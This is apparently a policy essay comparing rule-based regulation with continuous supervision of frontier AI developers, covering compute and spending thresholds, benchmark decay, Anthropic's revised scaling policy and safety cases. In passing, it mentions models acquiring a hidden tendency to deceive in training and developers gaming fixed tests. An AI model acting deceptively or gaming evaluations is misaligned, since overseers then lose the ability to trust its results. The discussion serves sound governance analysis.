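# Rule-Based and Dialogue-Based Supervision of Frontier AI Developers

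## Rules, supervisory dialogue and the few developers they would cover

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems among the most capable of their time. As of late 2026, the term usually means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though lists vary. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a primer from a Washington think tank, also counts the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a performance threshold and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

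The European Union, California and New York have laws on frontier AI development, but the US federal government, as Third Way notes, does not. Such laws are hard to draft because nobody is sure how large the risks are or which precautions work, and developers know far more about their own systems than any official does. One response is to specify in advance what developers must do and penalise those that don't. Another is to keep officials in continuing contact with each developer, with the right to see non-public information and some freedom to decide what to ask for as they learn.

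### One requirement, written three ways

Suppose a government wants developers to check, before they release a model, whether it could help someone break into computer networks.

A regulator could write a rule, which is a binding requirement specific enough that an official can check compliance without much judgement. An example is "Before release, the developer must run test suite T on the finished model, and must not release a model that solves more than 20 of its 100 tasks." It could instead write a principle, which is a binding requirement stated as a general aim, such as "Before release, the developer must take adequate steps to find and limit the model's ability to help with cyberattacks." The meaning of "adequate" stays open until somebody applies the principle to a case.

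Supervision is oversight by officials who have rights to non-public information and discretion to act on it. The statute behind it might contain either of those sentences, or both, but under supervision an official then reads the test results before release, asks why the developer tested an earlier version of the model, requests a second run with better tools, and delays the release if the answers are poor. This continuing exchange of questions, findings, requests and replies with one company is the supervisory dialogue.

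*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a rule, such as a motorway speed limit of 70 miles an hour, with a principle, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The limit gives drivers certainty and costs little to enforce. But whoever sets it must already know which speed is safe, and in a fast-changing field a fixed number soon goes out of date. People may also be tempted to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. Legislators can write a principle while good behaviour is still unclear, and leave firms, which probably know more, to work out how to comply. However, principles give firms less certainty, make compliance harder to verify, and carry some risk that nobody ends up responsible for the result.

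How specific a requirement is and how the regulator deals with the firm vary independently. A speed camera enforces a specific rule without conversation. Courts also apply a broad principle without conversation when they enforce a general duty of care only after an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues detailed requirements and also keeps inspectors at the plants. A proposal for AI from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the same mixture. Developers would publish safety frameworks that meet federal standards, undergo government examination, and file quarterly disclosures on how far AI has automated their own research.

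A regime also need not use one level of specificity throughout. Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a choice for each requirement, open to revision. Principles often develop into rules as good practice emerges, but American nuclear regulation moved the other way from the 1990s, because detailed requirements had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and still burdened operators heavily. For frontier AI, they advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, urgently building up regulatory expertise, and adding rules over time. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are immature and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. If those assumptions fail, they say, a heavier set of rules might be preferable. Close monitoring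 is necessary because if no official ever checks how a company meets a duty to take "adequate steps", the company decides for itself what "adequate" means.

### Wills's case for supervision

Peter Wills makes the most direct argument for supervising AI companies. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of a longer article, he takes bank supervision as his model and reduces it to strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it.

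Supervisors can obtain far more information than a published report contains. They can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data, all outside the normal process of investigating a suspected breach. They also have discretion over how to respond, from informal guidance to required changes to business practices, a delayed launch or formal enforcement. Access and discretion are each of little use without the other. Officials with wide discretion are guessing if they have no inside knowledge, while most outside assessors today have inside knowledge but no authority to act on it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

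The information powers are meant to narrow the gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what its supervisor knows. Some gap exists in every industry. It is widest for AI systems that a company uses internally and has not released, because outsiders cannot test them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that can result. To show that a law applies to a system, a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and who is using it, but the regulator often has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

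Wills would avoid this by putting the burden on the company from the start. A legislature would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would make targeted requests wherever a report raised concern. At first supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a deployment, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already proposed registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing.

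Wills does not think supervision suits every industry. His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a three-part test, and a government should supervise only where all three parts hold:

1. No other approach to regulation can achieve the objective.
2. The objective matters enough to outweigh the risks of giving public servants discretion.
3. Supervision could in fact achieve the objective.

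He concludes that frontier AI passes the test because no other form of regulation can reduce the risks while keeping the benefits of innovation. The first part of the test is demanding, and the argument that frontier AI meets it rests on uncertainty. If nobody can yet say what a good rule would be, a legislature that writes one anyway will probably stifle something useful or miss something dangerous. That seems right for some requirements but much less so for others. For example, a law can require companies to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days without relying on a supervisor's judgement. Taken strictly, the test therefore supports supervising the uncertain parts of a developer's work and leaving the rest to ordinary rules.

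The second part is hard to satisfy because Wills himself calls many of the most serious risks speculative. He answers that supervisors can watch for them without imposing much in the meantime. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about innovation, but a weaker one to concerns about the monitoring itself, such as the government holding sensitive files.

The third part depends heavily on staff. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points to Meta's ten-figure pay offers for top AI talent and doubts that governments can compete on salary. He also thinks the early successes of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, show what a government gains by cultivating talent. Wills hopes that public purpose and real decision-making authority will attract people whom the salary would not. That may work for a few dozen people,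 but nobody has tried it for a whole supervisory agency.

### Continuous attention from people who know the company

Supervision as Wills defines it could consist of just an annual visit. Supervision of the largest banks and of nuclear plants has two further features, both of which arguably suit AI.

Supervisory dialogue is continuous. Officials receive information all the time through frequent reports, automatic data feeds, unscheduled questions and regular meetings with everyone from board members to specialists. Most of this is light and routine, but every so often the officials examine one subject in depth. Supervisory dialogue also relies on dedicated officials, who work on one company and get to know its technology, its habits and the people who make its decisions. They may or may not be based in the company's offices. Nuclear inspectors work on site because so much of what they inspect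 is physical equipment, while a good deal of bank supervision happens remotely.

The argument for continuous supervision of AI developers starts with timing. Developers concentrate their safety testing around the release of a new model, yet some of the worst risks arise between releases, while staff use an unreleased model to write code or help train its successor. Continuous access could catch problems that an examination tied to release dates would catch too late. Wills also expects supervisors to learn of unannounced capability gains and see how a company uses its own AI tools. Continuous supervision is also harder to prepare for, because a company that knows which report is due can make that report look good but cannot prepare for every question an official might ask.

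Assigning officials to a single developer helps them deal with the complexity of what they supervise. Two developers may train, test and guard their models quite differently, so an official who rotates through all of them may never learn when an answer should seem odd for that company.

The comparison with banks and reactors has limits. Nuclear regulators can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and bank supervisors have standard measures of potential loss. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of how safe a model is, so an AI supervisor would have less to base its judgments on. This is a reason for flexible supervision, since the basis for good rules does not exist yet, but also a reason to worry about what that flexibility will produce. Even a large supervisory team sees mostly what the company has collected and sorted, and people who want to keep something from an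 official can discuss it in private.

### Why it matters that there are so few

Close supervision costs a great deal per company, so governments reserve it for industries with few firms where failure is very expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. If each had a dedicated team of fifteen, ten developers would need 150 officials, a small agency by federal standards. Supervising every business that builds on these models in the same way would be infeasible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that, with so few firms, the law can keep track of frontier development without a massive near-term increase in state capacity.

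Having few developers also changes behaviour, because the same company staff and officials deal with each other repeatedly. A company that conceals a problem will face harder questions for years, and an official who demands useless documents will have the next request answered slowly and by a lawyer. Wills counts this among the merits of discretion, since forthcoming companies can expect lighter supervision.

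Familiarity can also make officials too lenient. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, and Wills concedes that supervision is exposed to a weak form of it, in which officials become too deferential. The risk is greater when the company being supervised could hire an official at two or three times their current pay. (Bank regulators have tried remedies such as rotating staff.) Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources.

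Dominant companies can influence rules too, because legislators who know that they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and those people often work for these companies. But the damage is easier to see in rules. Anyone can read a weak rule and complain about it, whereas the public can't see a supervisor decide not to press a point in a confidential meeting.

Wills concedes several other dangers:

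- Officials with wide discretion may decide arbitrarily, or treat similar companies differently, which sits badly with the rule of law.
- Companies may not know what compliance requires until an official tells them.
- Supervisors may use their powers too vigorously and hold back useful products.
- A government office full of developers' secrets is an attractive target for hackers.
- The remit may widen year by year until the most serious risks get less attention than they should.

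He judges that none of these problems defeats the case, provided the government designs the regime with care and hires well, but much depends on that condition. Good design can help prevent leaks by having officials examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and it can help keep the supervisor's remit from widening by naming the risks it covers in statute. Arbitrariness and uncertainty are harder to prevent, because they come from the same discretion that lets a supervisor respond to something no legislator foresaw.

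### Regulating the company instead of the model

Each of these schemes needs a trigger, a fact that brings a developer under the law. Wills's example is the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the trigger should be a fact about the company instead.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. California's governor vetoed it that September. In the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation on each question, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. *Beyond Training*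 (2026) finds that current thresholds, including the EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations, still ignore the computation a model uses when it answers.

To count the operations, a legislature would have to decide whether to include computation used to produce artificial training data, to run training that failed and had to restart, or to continue a model's learning after release. It could settle each question, but no one would know whom the law covered until it had settled all of them. Defining coverage by dangerous capabilities instead would be worse, because a company could then stay outside the law by not looking for them.

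Regulating uses of AI has different problems. Users can seldom detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Use-based laws also apply very broadly. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer may guard an algorithmic secret badly, or fail to vet an employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems. It may also have one model that acts skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge about pathogens, and a weaker one that has this knowledge, which become dangerous only when somebody connects them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast it with medicines, which rarely change after they leave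 the factory. Their example of a threshold for covering a developer is $1 billion a year of spending on advanced AI research and development. They leave open whether its duties would be simple disclosure, oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's, or something in between, so the proposal fits rules and supervision equally well.

A spending trigger also partly solves the problem that a regulator needs information about a developer to get the power to ask for it, because large spending is hard to hide. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a press estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that money falls due over years, and not all of it is for research, but a regulator could guess that Anthropic is above the $1 billion threshold without access to its servers.

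Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that banking regulators saw firms behave strategically around fixed thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that a sham would be obvious among so few firms. Their reply is convincing for companies of this size.

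The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that are neither large nor at the frontier. In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI expected computing thresholds to go wrong unless somebody keeps updating them, partly because techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, put more capability into cheaper systems. A spending threshold has the same weakness. Under a definition like the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a model drops out of the frontier class once it falls more than a year behind, but it can still do everything it could do before. If last year's best model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company spending far less than $1 billion may soon have a model that can do the same.

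Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the serious risks that lie behind the frontier. They argue that entity-based regulation would still be necessary in such a world, even if it were not enough, because the largest developers would still meet new dangers first. This claim is narrower than the one they begin with, and more defensible. Officials inside the few leading companies could learn of a dangerous capability some months before it became cheap. But they would have no power over the developers who acquired it next, and the practical value of the warning would depend on what other parts of government did in those months.

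## Which requirements for AI can be written as rules

Wills would supervise only where no other form of regulation works, so the amount of supervision depends largely on how many requirements lawmakers could write as rules. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or an official settles the content of a standard afterwards. A standard in this sense is much the same as a principle.

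A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to do the research and consultation in advance, but it costs less to apply. Each time a standard comes up, the firm has to work out what it means, probably with a lawyer, and an official then has to decide whether the firm got it right.

### When a rule pays for itself

Let R be the cost of writing a rule and S the cost of writing a standard. Let c_r and c_s be the cost of applying each of them once, counting what the firm and the regulator both spend. If the requirement comes up n times before the rule goes out of date, the total costs are:

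- for the rule, R + n × c_r
- for the standard, S + n × c_s

The rule is cheaper when R + n × c_r is less than S + n × c_s. Moving the writing costs to one side and the application costs to the other gives the break-even condition:

n(c_s − c_r) > R − S

The left side is what the rule saves over its useful life, and the right side is the extra cost of writing it. Dividing the extra cost by the saving per application gives the number of applications at which the two sides are equal.

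This example uses invented numbers for a requirement to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A good rule costs $12 million to write, because the regulator has to build and check a set of tests, while a standard costs $2 million. Applying the rule to one model costs $100,000, and applying the standard costs $500,000. The rule therefore costs $10 million more to write but saves $400,000 per model, so it breaks even after 25 models. Suppose also that each company releases two models a year.

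| Who the requirement covers | Useful life of the rule | Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers | One year | 10 | $13 million | $7 million |
| Five developers | Five years | 50 | $17 million | $27 million |
| 5,000 firms | One year | 10,000 | $1,012 million | $5,002 million |

The rule pays for itself within a day if it covers 5,000 firms, but takes two and a half years if it covers five developers. If the tests become useless after one year, the regulator and the five developers will together have spent nearly twice what they needed to. Having few companies to regulate is therefore a reason to use standards, even if everybody fully understands the technology.

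This argument is not very strong, though, because n counts applications, not companies. If officials checked each developer's newest internal model every month, five developers would produce 60 applications a year, and the same rule would break even in five months. Continuous supervision therefore strengthens the case for using rules for its routine parts. Some rules, such as a deadline for reporting serious incidents, also take little effort to write and rarely need updating, so they may be worth writing even for five companies.

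Kaplow separates when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed the law is. A rule can have exceptions and categories, so when people complain, as they often do, that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, they may be comparing a crude rule with a careful judgement. Writing exceptions and categories raises R, and somebody has to know in advance which exceptions are worth having.

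### What the cost model leaves out

The condition above ignores wrong decisions, which for frontier AI could easily matter more than everything else in it. To include them, let e_r and e_s be the average harm that mistakes cause each time an official applies the rule or the standard. The condition becomes:

n[(c_s + e_s) − (c_r + e_r)] > R − S

Suppose that once in every 100 applications an ageing test clears a dangerous model that a careful official would have stopped, and that each such mistake does $100 million of damage. This adds an average of $1 million to the cost of each application of the rule, against a saving of $400,000. The rule then loses an average of $600,000 per application, so the total loss grows with each use. But the rule is cheaper if the official is overworked or too friendly with the company and just as often clears a dangerous model that the test would have stopped,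 so the case for a standard depends on who will apply it.

The model also leaves out gaming. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during tests. A developer that knows the exact tests could train its AI system on similar tasks until it passes, even though a determined user could still get the same dangerous help another way. An official applying a standard can make this harder by changing the test questions.

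Firms' uncertainty about what a standard requires is also missing. A company that misjudges the standard may have to delay a release or redo work, and a cautious company may hold back something harmless. This matters more when changing course is expensive. A developer can adjust the filters that block harmful requests fairly quickly, but repeating a training run because a regulator objected to the data is expensive. Requirements about training therefore need more advance notice than requirements about filters. On the other hand, the regulator learns from watching what firms do first, including what each precaution costs them, which it would have had to guess when writing a rule.

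Finally, applications of a rule stop counting toward n when the rule goes out of date, but the rule usually stays in force. Wansley (2015) argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* that an agency's analysis can at best fit a rule to the facts on the day the agency issues it. Knowledge of the risk then improves and safety technology gets cheaper, while the agency leaves the old rule in place because of inertia, pressure from firms or more urgent work. Every application of the outdated rule may then do harm.

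### How specific, and who decides

Schuett and colleagues offer a qualitative framework for deciding how specific each requirement should be. It starts by setting an upper limit on detail. Regulators should go into detail only where people understand the risk and know which behaviour reduces it. A strong need for legal certainty is a reason for more detail. So is a conflict between a company's interests and the public's, because the company will tend to read loose wording in its own favour, although close oversight can also address that.

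The next step in the framework is to decide whether the legislature, the regulator, or a body that publishes technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization, should supply the detail. The choice depends on who has the expertise, whose interests match the public's, how often the requirement will need updating, and whether the body that delegates the work can oversee it or take it back. Statutes usually take longest to change. Technical standards can also be slow to change if many parties have to agree, and industry may dominate the process. Following them is voluntary, but in the EU a company that follows certain official standards is presumed to have complied with the law.

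Schuett and colleagues apply this framework to nine safety practices that the British government listed before its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. They call it a coarse tool and say they are quite uncertain about the exact placements.

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for adding safeguards as capabilities grow | Abstract | Developers, with regulators overseeing them |
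| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract, even in technical standards | Developers |
| Reporting and sharing information | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws particular to AI | Regulators for the former, more delegation for the latter |
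| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing standards can be adapted | Standards bodies, with companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, though access for outside researchers can be more specific | Governments for broad areas, researchers and companies for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for objectives, developers for techniques |
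| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for recommendations only |

The requirement for evaluations is abstract mainly because of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators may give the model tools, rephrase the task, train it a little further or build software around it, and its performance can improve a lot. The best method varies from model to model, and the company's staff usually know it best. A model could therefore get a reassuring score under a detailed testing protocol without having been properly tested. Schuett and colleagues would allow a law to name the kinds of capability to test for, require independent third parties to take part and require companies to take the results into account in release decisions, but not to prescribe the testing methods.

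Reporting requirements are easier to write as rules, because regulators already know roughly which categories of information they want and developers already publish documents describing their models. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information, so a vague duty to be open might produce very little. Regulators routinely collect information, so they can write this requirement themselves instead of handing it to a standards body that industry might dominate.

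Security falls between them. Good protection depends on details of a company's systems, and experts don't know which AI-specific attacks will prove practical. They have still drafted fairly prescriptive guidance, probably because national security agencies have long experience with sophisticated attackers. Some of that experience is classified, so the government may know more than the companies do. American nuclear regulators also began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology first, and they wrote detailed rules for reactors early on. Schuett and colleagues warn that this limits nuclear power as a precedent for AI. No government has more expertise than the industry in testing AI models.

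### Thresholds and tests that went out of date

The framework dates from 2024, and several numbers that a legislator might have put into a rule have aged badly since then.

Training computation is the only threshold that governments have used on any scale. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order required reports above 10^26, a level that Schuett and colleagues described in 2024 as beyond any existing system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 for reasons that had little to do with the threshold.

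As computing power gets cheaper, more companies cross such a threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so some dangerous models fall below it. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, to use an invented rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, barely above the European threshold and far below the American one. Distillation and extra computation when a model answers make training computation an even worse measure of capability, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1-mini suggested.

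This is damaging if a government uses the threshold to decide which models are safe, but much less so if it only uses it to decide which companies have to fill in a form, because including a company unnecessarily then does little harm. A government could also keep such a threshold and add a second trigger, such as spending, to catch some of what it misses.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, have gone out of date faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath mathematics test in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. No law uses skill at mathematics as a threshold, but anyone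 who had set a limit of 50% on a test like this in mid-2025 would probably have expected models to take many years to reach it.

Benchmarks also need correcting, which is a problem for rules that set a maximum score. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, had similar errors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty checks lower a model's score and exposure in training raises it, so a regulator enforcing a maximum score would not have known whether the score understated or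 overstated the model's ability.

Even a sound benchmark gives different scores depending on the harness, the software around the model that passes it tasks and manages its memory. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize Foundation gave the model 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another harness whose memory features OpenAI had designed, with both results published on the same day. A rule that set a limit of 80% without naming the harness would have let the developer decide whether its model passed by choosing the harness. Schuett and colleagues raised roughly the same concern about elicitation.

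METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon has no maximum in principle, but measuring it requires long enough tasks, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current set. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A rule requiring extra safeguards for any model with a horizon over 24 hours would be clear, but at present nobody could say whether a model had crossed that threshold.

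METR's estimates have also changed when the models have not. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and two months later a correction to the method cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. If a rule set the limit at five hours, a full 20% cut would move the model from above the limit to below it, at 256 minutes. Such corrections are good for research, but a company that had delayed a release because of the earlier figure might go to court.

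### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Developers have also tried to write rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the best-known attempt. In such policies, as Schuett and colleagues describe them, a company names capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, promises to test for those capabilities, and says what it will do if it finds them. It also promises to pause if it can't put the safeguards in place. This last promise is the most rule-like, because an outsider could in principle check whether the company had paused.

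Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned safety work, and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains its reasoning, with outside review in some cases.

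One reason Anthropic gave was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, so tests could fail to either establish or rule out a danger. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that if a careful developer paused by itself, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

Critics attribute the change to competition and consider the difficulty of writing good thresholds secondary at most. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The policy's text gives this reading some support. If vague thresholds were the whole problem, Anthropic could have rewritten them, or kept a looser promise to stop whenever it judged the danger too great. How close a rival is does not affect how dangerous a model is or how well anyone can measure the danger.

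Both accounts are probably right about different parts of the policy. Ambiguous tests explain why Anthropic would prefer a reasoned report to a list of thresholds, but only competition explains the condition about a lead. Ambiguity gives lawmakers a reason to avoid firm rules. Competition is a reason to adopt them, because a law that stopped every developer in the same circumstances would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping among the companies it covers, though not the disadvantage relative to competitors abroad.

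### Seven assumptions, two years later

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice to start mostly with principles and add rules later. Most have held up, some better than others.

- Risks are poorly understood and change quickly. OpenAI first treated a launch as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework in February 2026, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level that September. Detailed cyber rules from the beginning of the year would have been written with much weaker models in mind.
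- Many safety practices are still new. This is clearly true of evaluations, given what happened to the benchmarks. It was never as true of reporting or basic security.
- Developers are best placed to improve safety practices. They have the models, the money and many of the researchers. But METR first developed the type of policy that Anthropic and others adopted, and METR is not a developer, so this assumption looks too generous to the companies.
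- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Anthropic's condition about competitors is good evidence for this. There is some evidence on the other side, since Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved a planned release. Schuett and colleagues admit that they don't know whether bad incentives favour rules, because companies will bend principles, or principles, because companies will game rules.
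- Regulators lack expertise and information. This still seems right for the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute has more expertise, but it is not a regulator and can't compel a developer to do anything.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. There is hardly any record to test this against.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Companies that sign computing agreements on the scale that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe can afford lawyers. A small company approaching the frontier might find it harder.

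The advice depends most on Schuett and colleagues' claim that regulators can assess whether a safety practice is adequate much more easily than they can specify an adequate one. This is plausible when a company's work is visibly poor, for example when it tested an old version of the model, but less so when the work looks good. To tell that a developer has underestimated what its model can do, an official needs to know of a better method of elicitation, or at least suspect that one exists, and the same knowledge would have helped to write the rule. Regulators could hire outside experts, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, but many of the best ones work for the companies or hope to.

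### Safety cases as an alternative to detailed rules

A safety case makes that judgement easier. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and the decision-maker relies on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in these industries used to show that a product was safe by following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules gave companies no reason to think about the safety of the whole system.

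Unlike with a checklist, the system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer has to explain why the required tests and their results mean that the risk is acceptable, not just show that it ran the tests. If it relies on the capability thresholds in its own safety framework, it has to defend those too.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for a model that anyone can use through a free online account. It has four parts:

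- The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who has access to it. It also includes a margin for improvement after release, covering a year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer must write a new case.
- The objective is a limit on risk. In the example, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or higher.
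- The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it lacks every capability that would be needed.
- The evidence includes evaluation results, reports from outside testers and experts' views on where the limits of dangerous capability lie.

They offer this only as an illustration and don't claim it would be sufficient. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in N years of observation, one can be about 95% confident that the yearly rate is below 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, as the objective requires, a developer would have to observe 30 million years of use without an incident, or 30 million comparable systems for a year. A developer can't do that, so it has to argue from what the model can't do, and that argument weakens as models gain capabilities. For more capable models, a developer would have to show that its safeguards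 work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Safety cases have also drawn doubts in industries that have used them for decades. Critics say they give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that they work, though practitioners mostly believe they do. The difficulty of review seems especially serious for AI, since a company with hundreds of researchers could produce a long, persuasive document with a flaw that a small government team couldn't find.

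Safety cases still need rules. "File a safety case 30 days before release" is a rule, and a clerk could check whether a company had complied. Deciding whether the safety case is good enough requires judgement. If a law contained only the filing requirement, companies would have to submit documents but do very little else.

### The case for firm rules now

People who want firm rules can accept most of this and still object to waiting. Judgement requires skilled officials, and governments don't yet have enough of them, but a small staff can enforce a filing deadline or a duty to keep records from the day it comes into force. Rules are also public, and they make it harder for one company to negotiate lighter requirements than its rivals. Competition is another argument for rules, which Anthropic's change of policy illustrates. A company's promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw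 it when keeping it puts it at a disadvantage.

Schuett and colleagues concede that legislation could already be at least as specific as the commitments 16 companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing safety frameworks. They also say that a heavier set of rules might be better if adequate safety measures existed and lawmakers could describe them, if people outside the companies could develop safety measures equally well, or if legal certainty mattered more. Such rules might list permitted training procedures, ban particular capabilities or cap the computation used in training. A computation cap would be easy to state but would restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones.

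The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation is more moderate. Its requirements for published frameworks, government examinations and quarterly disclosures involve different amounts of judgement. Anyone can check whether a framework is public, but checking whether it meets a federal standard may take more judgement, depending on how the standard is worded. Government examinations are a form of supervision.

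Quarterly disclosure of how far AI has automated a company's own research is hard to write as a rule because the quantity is hard to define, even though it looks like the most straightforward of the requirements. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Both figures describe automation at the same company within a few months of each other. If the rule didn't define the measure, each developer could report whichever one suited it, and officials couldn't compare the answers. Writing a definition into the statute, however, would commit officials to a measure that might mean little in two years.

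Even so, the rule could be worth having, because a poor measure reported every quarter on the same basis would still show a sudden change, and officials could ask developers about what it missed. This is a reason to let the regulator write and revise the definition, while the statute sets the duty to report and the deadline.

Those who prefer judgement reply that early rules do harm as well as missing their target. They argue that companies move staff towards whatever the rule measures, lawyers replace safety researchers in discussions with the regulator, and outdated requirements stay in force for the reasons that Wansley gives. An expiry date would help with the last problem, but the rule might then not apply often enough to recover the cost of writing it. In the invented example above, a rule for five developers that lapsed after 18 months would apply only 15 times, so it would save $6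 million but cost an extra $10 million to write. A cheap reporting rule could easily still be worth writing under such a limit, but an elaborate test of dangerous capabilities probably wouldn't be, unless most of the old test remained usable at each renewal.

For the cyberattack requirement, this suggests a statute that requires the developer to test before release, give officials the full results by a fixed date and wait for an answer. A separate document, which the regulator can change in weeks, would set the tests and the score that triggers extra safeguards. The regulator could then tighten that score quickly when it learned of a better attack, but it could also loosen the score quickly after a call from the developer. The public might not hear about either change unless the statute also required the regulator to publish its reasons.

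## How bank supervisors learn about large banks and influence them

American bank supervisors already make most of their demands in private and can revise them quickly. Wills uses them as his model for supervising AI, and Anthropic has compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to bank examiners. Banks have had supervisors long enough for economists to measure some of the effects.

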